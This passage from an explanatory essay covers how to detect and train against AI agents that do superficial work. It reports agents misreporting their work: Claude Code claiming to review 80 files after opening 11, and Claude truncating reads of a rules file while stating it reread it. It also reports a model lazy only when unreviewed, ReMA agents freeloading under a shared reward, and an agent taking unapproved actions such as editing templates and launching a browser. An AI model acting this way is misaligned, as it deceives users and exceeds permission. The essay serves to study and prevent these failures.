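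The prompt may have contributed to this by telling agents to "run a simple test". A user who wants a particular experiment to work should name that experiment in the request, along with the output that would prove it worked.

Anthropic gives similar advice in its guide to Claude Code's goal command, which keeps the agent working until a condition is met. The guide recommends specifying one measurable end state (such as an empty queue or a passing test), how to prove it has been reached, and any constraints, such as leaving other files alone. It also suggests setting a limit, such as 20 turns. Osmani's *Practical Loop Engineering* quotes guidance that clear criteria spare Claude from deciding what is "good enough".

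### Splitting the work and keeping a list

A precise request doesn't prevent an agent from stopping early, but splitting the work limits the damage. In the earlier example, an agent with a 2% chance of stopping before each file covered about 39 of the 80 on average. If a program instead starts ten separate runs of eight files each, the average total is

10 × (0.98 + 0.98² + … + 0.98⁸) ≈ 73

If a run stops early, it now misses at most eight files. The calculation assumes the same risk per file, but shorter runs may lower that risk because they fill less of the context window. Splitting doesn't prevent mistakes on individual files. It also hides problems that span batches, so a final run should review the findings together.

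A program or the user should make the batches, because an agent that chooses them can leave files out, and every later check will use the incomplete list. For the same reason, a checklist should copy the file names and requirements exactly, unlike the paraphrased notes that hurt Devin's performance.

*KISS Sorcar* (2026) describes a coding assistant that must complete a checklist before it finishes. The agent has to reread every file it changed, compare the result with each of the user's requirements, and keep working if any check fails. The last rule is there because a model may otherwise dismiss a failure as minor. After deleting its temporary files, the agent must also list the folder, so that anyone can check the deletion in the log instead of relying on the agent's word.

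### Who should check the work

A checklist is weaker if the agent marks its own work. *When May an Agent Stop?* tested this on 288 cases that were not ready to finish, for example because an answer was missing or the evidence was about the wrong item. Accepting the agent's self-check would have ended 252 of them too early. A second model that read the whole log approved only 56 of them, but it also rejected 18 of 36 complete tasks.

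The method that required evidence made no mistakes of either type. For each required answer, the agent had to submit the value, the supporting tool results and the calculation. An ordinary program with no language model then checked that no answer was missing and that each result existed and was for the right item and date, and repeated the calculation. When the researcher removed the check for missing answers, all 36 cases with an answer left out passed.

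The planted faults matched requirements the program was built to check, so its perfect score is less surprising than it looks. The program also can't detect a requirement the user forgot to list. Still, the comparison suggests using a program for any check that amounts to counting or matching, and a model only for what a program can't judge.

When a model has to judge output, it helps to give it less to read. In *Procedural Knowledge Improves Agentic LLM Workflows* (2025), a separate model sees only the output files of the current step, and the next step can't begin until it approves them. The researchers say limiting what the model sees makes its verdicts more consistent.

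*VReAct* (2026) argues that the agent must not be able to overrule the checker, so the harness enforces the checker's verdict instead of passing it to the agent as advice. After a fixed number of rejections, the run ends with a report of which stage failed instead of a poorer answer.

### The 80-file task as a prompt and procedure

Here is how Russell's user could have applied these measures to the 80 files, with an invented purpose for the review:

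> Review every file named in files.txt for errors that could lose or corrupt customer records. We are moving these records to a new database next week, so an error in even a minor file could matter.
>
> Read each file from beginning to end. For each one, add a row to review.csv with the file name, one sentence on what the file does, and every problem you found, with its line number and the text of that line. If you found none, write "none found".
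>
> Fix a problem if you can do so within that file. Otherwise, describe the fix in the row. Do not change the tests.
>
> The work is done when review.csv has a row for every name in files.txt and all the tests pass. If you cannot finish, list the files you have not read in full. An accurate partial review is useful to us.
>
> Keep your final message under 150 words. This limit does not apply to review.csv.

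A script would create the list of 80 names, divide it into ten batches of eight, and start a new run for each batch with only those eight names in files.txt. When the agent tried to finish, the script would compare the rows in review.csv with the list and use the log to check how many lines of each file the agent's tools had returned.

If anything was missing, the script would send the agent the names of the affected files and tell it to continue. After two attempts, it would mark the remaining files as unreviewed and move on to the next batch. According to Anthropic, a stop hook in Claude Code can run this kind of script.

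| Measure | What it would catch | What could still get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the rows with the list | Files missing from the report | Invented rows for unopened files |
| Counting the lines read in the log | Invented rows and partly read files | Careless reading |
| Comparing quoted lines with the files | Invented problems | Real problems that the agent missed |
| Running the tests | Fixes that break something the tests cover | Faults that the tests don't cover |
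| Separate batches | Nothing, but an early stop affects at most eight files | Problems that span two batches |
| A second review of some files | Careless reading of those files | Mistakes in the other files |

Claude Code opened only 11 files but reported on all 80, so the log check matters most. The first row would have been enough if it had reported only on the files it opened.

An agent with a perfect log may still have missed problems. The agents that Smyth and colleagues tested missed some planted defects in lines they had read. A user who needs to know how carefully an agent reads can plant a few harmless errors in copies of the files and count how many it reports.

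Someone who can't write a script can pick a few files at random and look for them in the log. This spot check is likely to catch an agent that skipped most of the files, but it can easily miss a few omissions. If the agent skipped 69 of 80 files, three random picks have a 99.8% chance of including at least one skipped file. If it skipped only four, the chance is 14%.

### Where these remedies fall short

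A command that keeps an agent working doesn't necessarily improve the result. In *Fable 5 vs. GPT-5.6 Sol on an NP-Hard Problem* (July 2026), Azam had two models design fibre-optic networks for three French cities, using as little cable as possible. Each model made three ordinary runs and three with the goal command, with 30 minutes for each run.

The goal command produced a shorter network in four of the six pairs, but the improvements were small and the occasional setbacks were large. On average, it made networks longer for both models, by 759 units of cable for Fable 5 and 868 for Sol. In the worst case, Sol's network was 17% longer than in the matching ordinary run. Azam concludes that the command isn't a generic "try harder" switch, because it can also give the model more time to develop a bad idea.

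Six pairs are too few to measure an average effect, and one bad run decided the result for each model. The task also had no clear end point, since a slightly shorter network might always exist. A review of 80 files has a clear end point, so the command may work better there.

In Claude Code, the command decides whether the work is done by having a small model read the conversation after each turn and judge whether the agent has met the condition. According to Anthropic, this model can't open files or run commands. If the agent writes that it has reviewed all 80 files, the model can only look for supporting tool results in the conversation. The condition should therefore require the agent to display the output of a command that counts the finished rows.

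Agents can also satisfy a check without doing what it was meant to ensure. The essay *Claude’s malicious compliance and normalization of deviance* describes a hook that periodically instructed Claude to reread a file of coding rules and then write "I reread CLAUDE2.md". Claude opened the right file each time and wrote the sentence, but set the reading tool to return only the first part of the file. It read 30 lines the first two times it did this, and later as few as five.

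A script that looked only for the sentence, or for a tool call naming the file, would have passed all of these readings, which is why the procedure above counts lines. The user responded by banning partial reads, explaining the purpose of the hook, and asking Claude to grade its own compliance. The essay doesn't report whether this worked. Self-grading is the weakest of the three measures because Claude had already misreported the same task.

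One reader of the essay argued that Claude was right to skim, because unexplained orders in capital letters look like rules it can skip without anyone minding. Skimming may be a sensible way to handle a cluttered prompt, but Claude should have said that it had read only part of the file.

Hooks also have to let the agent stop eventually, as the one in Laurenzo's audit did. Anthropic's goal command stops when Claude replies for several turns without using a tool. The end of a run therefore doesn't prove the work is complete. The script should record whether the agent passed the check or ran out of attempts.

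### Costs, and when a short answer is better

Checking can take much less time and money than the work itself. In *When May an Agent Stop?*, requiring evidence added an average of 4,653 tokens, 2.3 seconds and a quarter of a cent per task. Those tasks were small, though, and someone has to write the requirements.

Reading the files costs more. Belotti and colleagues list GPT-5.4's price in March 2026 as $2.50 per million input tokens. At that price, and again assuming 5,000 tokens per file, reading all 80 files once costs $1.00, compared with 14 cents for 11 files.

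An agent's real bill can be much higher, because the harness sends the earlier conversation again with every request. If the agent opens one file per request in a single run, the model processes

5,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 80) = 16.2 million tokens

which would cost $40.50 before any discount for cached text. Ten runs of eight files need only 1.8 million tokens, or $4.50. Splitting the task can therefore make it cheaper as well as more complete.

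Asking a model for more reasoning often isn't worth the extra time. The Wharton lab found that reasoning models told to think step by step improved only marginally and took 20% to 80% longer to answer. Non-reasoning models improved modestly on average, but their answers became less consistent.

Many requests need none of these measures. A one-line answer is enough when the user wants a single setting or can check the answer at a glance, and a rough draft that the user plans to rewrite doesn't need a checklist. The full procedure is worth using when the user needs every item covered and wouldn't otherwise notice a gap.

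## Training methods that reduce superficial work

A user's checks improve one run at a time, but training can change how a model behaves in every run. Developers can change the examples the model learns from, the work it is rewarded for, or the character that post-training gives it. Researchers have tested a few of these methods on effort, but most only on other traits, such as malice or distress.

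### Examples of complete work

The most direct method is to train a model on transcripts in which an agent finishes the job. For example, the agent opens all 80 files it was given, records a finding for each and describes accurately what it did. If a model works like a mixture of writers, training on such transcripts should give more weight to the thorough writers.

Soligo and colleagues found an easy way to make examples for training Gemma to reply calmly. They added reassuring sentences to the prompts, kept only the replies with almost no frustration, and deleted the reassurance before training. A developer could likewise train for thoroughness by asking for exhaustive work, keeping only the replies that cover every item, and deleting the request before training.

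But training on 650 of the calm examples, mixed with 500 ordinary ones, failed to reduce Gemma's frustration even on the same kind of number puzzle. *Direct preference optimisation*, which uses pairs of replies to the same prompt and makes the better reply more likely relative to the worse one, worked much better. After training on 280 pairs, the share of highly frustrated replies fell from 35% to 0.3%. All the pairs came from number puzzles, but the improvement carried over to other questions.

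If effort behaves the same way, developers should train models on pairs of complete and incomplete replies instead of on complete replies alone. This is a guess, because the evidence comes from a different trait. However, one of the researchers' checks is relevant to effort. A model could become calmer by abandoning hard problems, but Gemma's scores on competition maths and graduate-level science did not fall.

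### Rewards for verified steps

A grader that sees only the final report rewards a convincing report. A developer can instead reward each file whose contents appear in the log:

R = files read / 80 − λ × tokens

With the earlier figures of 5,000 tokens per file and λ = 0.0000005, reading each file adds 1/80 = 0.0125 to the reward, and the token penalty subtracts 0.0025. Reading the next file therefore always increases the total reward, and a false report adds nothing extra. Skipping a file would increase the reward only if the penalty per token were more than five times as high.

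The agent could still open files without reading them carefully, as Claude did when it reread only a few lines of a user's coding rules. To discourage this, a developer can plant errors in the training files and reward the agent for each one it finds. The reward also has to match the request, since rewarding the agent for every file it opens would teach it to read all 80 even when one search would be enough.

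### Length penalties for complete answers only

Developers still need some limit on length. They can subtract a length penalty from the reward only when the answer is correct and complete, and give zero reward otherwise. FrogNano's training used a similar rule, penalising only successful runs that exceeded a token allowance.

Applying the penalty only to successful runs removes a reason to give up on hard tasks. Suppose success is rewarded with 1 point, and full work succeeds with probability q and incurs a penalty of 0.20. If every run is penalized, full work averages q − 0.20, so an agent that gives up at once and gets zero does better whenever q is below 20%. If only successful runs are penalized, full work averages 0.80q, which is better than zero whenever the agent has any chance of success.

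However, the condition does almost nothing to deter skipping files. An agent that reads 11 files and claims to have read 80 now earns 0.9725 × (1 − p) on average, where p is the probability that the grader catches it. Full work earns 0.80, so skipping earns more whenever p is below about 17.7%, compared with 17.25% under the ordinary penalty. The grader counts an accepted false report as complete, so the condition works only if the grader detects false reports.

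Penalizing tokens only above an allowance helps more. If the allowance is 400,000 tokens, which is enough to read every file, an agent that does all the work gets a reward of 1, and one that skips some of it gets less as long as the grader catches some of the skipping. But nothing discourages an agent from using the whole allowance on a small task, so the allowance has to depend on the size of the job. These results are calculated rather than measured.

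### Rewards for admitting unfinished work

OpenAI's training of Codex raised the rate of correct admissions of failure from 15% to 85% on tasks with planted problems. This is good evidence that rewards can make reports more honest, but developers have to set the size of these rewards carefully.

In the earlier example, an agent that has read 11 files gains by lying about it unless the grader catches the lie more than 86% of the time. If the developer also deducts F points for a caught lie, honesty pays when

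p > 0.8625 / (1 + F)

Deducting one point lowers the threshold to 43%, and deducting four lowers it to 17%.

If the developer instead added a bonus for admitting that some files were unread, any bonus above 0.69 would make an honest report on 11 files earn more than reading all 80, and the model would learn to stop early and say so. Penalising false claims avoids this problem, although a very large penalty could make a model reluctant to report success even when it has finished.

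### When one model leaves the work to another

When developers train models to work together, a shared reward can hide which of them did the work. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied ReMA, a system in which one agent plans the solution to a maths problem and another carries out the steps. Both agents are the same model with different instructions. Every turn gets the same reward, which depends only on the final answer.

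After training, the second agent often returned a blank response or just summarised the plan. The researchers measured its contribution by blocking the model's attention to one step and recording how much its predictions for the next step changed. As training went on, the second agent's influence fell almost to zero while the planner's grew. The pair scored 74.4% on one maths test after training, slightly below its 75.0% before.

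Zhang and colleagues blame part of ReMA's training formula. To stop long attempts from dominating, the formula divides each turn's training signal by the number of turns in the attempt:

g = Z / T

Z is what the turn would otherwise contribute, and T is the number of turns. If one attempt succeeds in two turns and another in six, each turn of the shorter attempt counts three times as much, other things being equal. Conversations with a lazy agent tended to be shorter early in training, so the successful ones among them got a stronger boost.

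The paper adds that when both attempts fail, training discourages the shorter one less. But its formula implies the opposite, because dividing by a smaller number makes penalties larger as well as rewards. The formula therefore favours short successes and long failures, and doesn't by itself show that training will make a model lazy. The experiments are better evidence, since the remedy worked less well when the researchers kept the division.

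Their remedy also rewards each step for its influence, meaning how much it changes the next step, averaged over similar steps from different attempts. It adds a restart marker, which lets the second agent discard its earlier replies and begin again. A restart earns a reward if discarding those replies makes a correct final answer more likely, or a wrong one less likely.

| Average score on seven maths benchmarks | 7-billion-parameter model | 14-billion-parameter model |
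|---|---|---|
| One agent, trained alone | 55.08 | 58.05 |
| Two agents, trained with ReMA | 51.97 | 57.24 |
| Two agents, trained with the remedy | 58.43 | 62.49 |

So adding a second agent made the results worse until the researchers changed the training. Just telling the ReMA agents not to give trivial replies helped a little. It raised the smaller model's score on the first test from 74.4% to 75.6%, while the full remedy raised it to 78.4%.

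Each part of the remedy seems to help. On a set of olympiad problems, the smaller model scored 52.3% with the full remedy, 50.6% without restarts, 47.9% with the division put back, and 45.3% without the influence reward. Some of the other differences are less impressive than they look. For example, a fall from 20% to 13% on a 2024 competition with 30 problems is a difference of only two problems.

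The remedy still rewards correct answers, partly because an agent can influence the next step without doing useful work. In a team that reviews 80 files, an agent might also do useful work by reading a file carefully and finding nothing wrong, yet barely affect what the others do next. A reward for influence could teach it to exaggerate minor problems, a risk the maths experiments don't test.

### Inoculation prompting

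Training data often contain both good and bad habits. A set of skilled coding transcripts might include many in which the agent skipped files. With *inoculation prompting*, a developer can keep such data by adding an instruction to follow the bad habit during training, then removing the instruction afterward.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) showed in *Inoculation Prompting* that asking for a habit during training can keep a model from adopting it. GPT-4.1 normally learned both habits when trained on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the researchers put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example, the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. In another test, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. Adding the instruction only to the Spanish half produced a model that reliably answered in French.

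Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the habit less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its behaviour in general. Marks and colleagues explain the method in terms of character, comparing the model to a child who learns to be a bully when praised for bullying, but learns to act when praised for playing a bully in a school play.

A developer could add the instruction "Check only some of the files" to the incomplete coding transcripts. The model should then learn to treat skipping files as following an instruction rather than as a trait of the Assistant. However, Tan and colleagues did not test any traits related to effort. The closest case is Anthropic's finding that training on cheating did not lead to other misbehaviour when the prompts had asked for cheating.

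Some of their other results suggest that the wording would matter. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" largely stopped training on insecure code from making a model misbehave more broadly, but the model still wrote insecure code. Similarly, an instruction to be a lazy assistant might keep carelessness from spreading without stopping the model from skipping files. Later prompting these models with "You write insecure code" still brought out broad misbehaviour, so a user who asks a model trained with the lazy instruction for a quick look might get more shortcuts than intended.

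The method also depends on the instruction producing the trait. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that instructions to behave harmfully often didn't produce that behavior, perhaps because the model refused. This may be a smaller problem for effort, because a model is less likely to refuse a request to skip some files.

### Persona vectors and the Assistant Axis

Developers can also look for a trait in the model's internal activity. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automated method that compares this activity between replies that show a trait and replies that don't. The difference is a *persona vector*. Adding the vector for sycophancy, for example, causes a model to flatter the user.

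Subtracting the vector for an unwanted trait after training reduced the trait but also made the models less capable. Adding the vector during training worked better. Because the vector was already pushing the model towards the trait, training changed the model less in that direction. When the researchers then removed the vector, the model behaved well with little or no loss of ability. Researchers can also use vectors to find training examples that are likely to strengthen a trait, including some that another model had missed.

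The main experiments covered malice, sycophancy and making things up, and apathy was one of a few additional traits. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) extended the method to 53 traits, including "conscientious" and "apathetic", and defined "apathetic" partly as giving "minimal effort or engagement". Steering made one small model, Qwen3-8B, sound much more apathetic.

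But these tests measured what the models wrote in single replies. One apathy question, for example, came from a user who had just lost a job. Both models that Zeng and colleagues tested also scored highly on nine traits meant to describe agents, such as being resourceful and goal-oriented, but the questions were about how the model would proceed. A model can describe an excellent plan for reviewing 80 files and then open only 11 of them. The conscientiousness test in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) is even further from real work, since it consists of yes-or-no questions about attitudes.

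Researchers have found directions related to diligence, but none of these studies steered an agent and counted the items it completed. Some evidence also suggests that laziness differs from traits of tone. Kane and colleagues trained five small models, each with a different hidden fault. One left out items from a list, but only when told in its instructions that nobody would review the reply. Ten standard attempts to expose the faults couldn't distinguish the models from fault-free versions.

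When the researchers fine-tuned only part of each model's weights, as in their tests on Gemma, they could tell the models with hidden faults from the others, because those models began to show the faults openly sooner. For most faults, the difference was clearest when they updated 3% to 10% of the weights, but for laziness they had to update 10% to 50%. Even the model with hidden laziness was slow to become openly lazy. The researchers suspect this is because laziness affects how many items a reply covers, whereas the other faults show up in ordinary prose.

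This is a reason not to assume that a fix for sycophancy would also stop a model from skipping files. It also shows that a developer could believe a fix had worked even though the model does complete work only under review.

*The Assistant Axis* identifies a direction in a model's internal activity that separates the Assistant from other characters. During a conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted away from the Assistant and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Keeping the model's activity within a safe range along this direction counteracted this behavior. In other tests, the same limit roughly halved harmful replies without lowering scores on standard benchmarks.

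Nobody seems to have tested whether this kind of limit keeps an agent thorough. It could help if long, repetitive tasks also cause drift. It wouldn't help with shortcuts that the Assistant itself learned in post-training.

### Four ways to handle emotional language

Developers also have to decide what a model should write about tedium or frustration. Marks and colleagues set out four options:

1. Train the assistant to say that it has no emotions, and minimise emotional language.
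2. Train it to express whatever users prefer, such as constant eagerness to help.
3. Interfere as little as possible. The assistant would then probably imitate emotional language from its training text, including text by earlier assistants.
4. Give it a stock answer, which says that the status of AI emotions is unclear and that it was trained to respond this way.

They don't know which is best, but they worry that the first two could teach the model to conceal things. If a warm, sociable person claimed to have no feelings, most people would suspect that person of hiding them. A model that has learned about people from text may draw the same conclusion about the Assistant, and portray it as less honest in general. Constant eagerness towards an abusive user could have a similar effect. They can't predict the side effects of the stock answer, because it is so unlike anything a person would say.

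They make a related argument about assistants that must keep their instructions secret. Such an assistant can say that it has no instructions or that it can't disclose them. They recommend the second answer because the first trains the Assistant to lie. By the same reasoning, training a model to sound delighted by 80 nearly identical files might make it slightly more willing to claim falsely that it had read them all. They don't report a test of this prediction.

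Their essay also suggests adding stories about AIs that are comfortable with their work to the training text, because a model that portrays the Assistant as a person forced to do menial work may also portray it as resentful. They cite a 2026 study in which more descriptions of well-behaved AIs led to a better-behaved assistant.

### Does suppression teach concealment?

The best evidence that training can change more than a model's wording comes from Gemma. Soligo and colleagues found that their training also reduced internal signs of negative emotion, even when the model was processing very frustrated text. Training only the later layers, which are closer to the output, had little effect, whereas training a few middle layers worked almost as well as training all of them. If the model had merely learned to censor its words, training the later layers should have been enough.

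The result comes from one model. Even after training, when the researchers made the model continue an extremely frustrated reply, 38% of its continuations were still highly frustrated. They warn that more capable models could learn to hide such states, and that training a model to keep emotion out of its reasoning could remove a useful warning sign.

Evidence for concealment is mostly indirect. Claude's reasoning sometimes sounded calm while it was being steered with the "desperate" vector, which shows that calm text can accompany an internal state that affects the work. However, training Claude to sound calm didn't cause that state.

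One reader of Marks and colleagues' essay asked for surprising predictions made in advance. A good one to test would be a prediction about how training a model to deny ever finding work tedious affects how often it falsely claims to have finished a task. Researchers could compare that model with a copy trained to leave the subject alone.

There is also a good case for plain, unemotional assistants. Complaints about a task rarely help the user and may accompany worse work. Marks and colleagues note that Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and that its reasoning seemed to get worse when it did. Remarks about being tired or bored can also mislead users about why a model stopped.

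An assistant can write plainly without denying anything, for example by reporting that it has read 11 files and stopped, without mentioning how it feels. Most of the concealment argument doesn't apply to this style, because that argument is about false denials and false enthusiasm. The assistant may still have a human-like character beneath the plain style, since Anthropic's *persona selection model* describes human-like behaviour as the default result of training. But GPT-5.2 remained almost entirely technical in the frustration tests, so a plain style is achievable.

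### When training for effort goes too far

Training a model to do more work may lead it to do more than the user wants. Rewards for detail can make it ramble, as Ma and Liu note, and rewards for long reasoning can make it keep checking an answer it has already settled on.

Agents can also take actions that nobody requested. In June 2026, Willison (2026, *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*) asked Claude Fable 5 to look through a web application's dependencies to help find the cause of an unwanted scrollbar. He left his computer, and when he returned, Claude was opening browser windows, although he hadn't told it to use a browser.

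Claude had written test pages and worked out its own way to take screenshots of particular windows. It had edited the application's templates so that the faulty dialog would open automatically, and built a small web server to collect measurements from the page. Partway through, a safety limit switched the session to Claude Opus, which finished the fix. The fix was two lines long, and the session would have cost about $12 at full price.

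Some of this work was useful. Claude failed to reproduce the fault in automated test browsers and confirmed the cause only after opening Safari. But Willison hadn't approved any of these steps, and he worried about what such a persistent agent could do if it came across malicious instructions.

A grader that checked only whether the agent had found the cause would give this run full marks. A reward for every verified step might encourage even more steps. Developers can instead reward only the steps a task requires and deduct points for changes outside the request. The required steps are easy to identify when the user has listed 80 files, but harder when the user asks for the cause of a fault and doesn't say how far the agent may go to find it.
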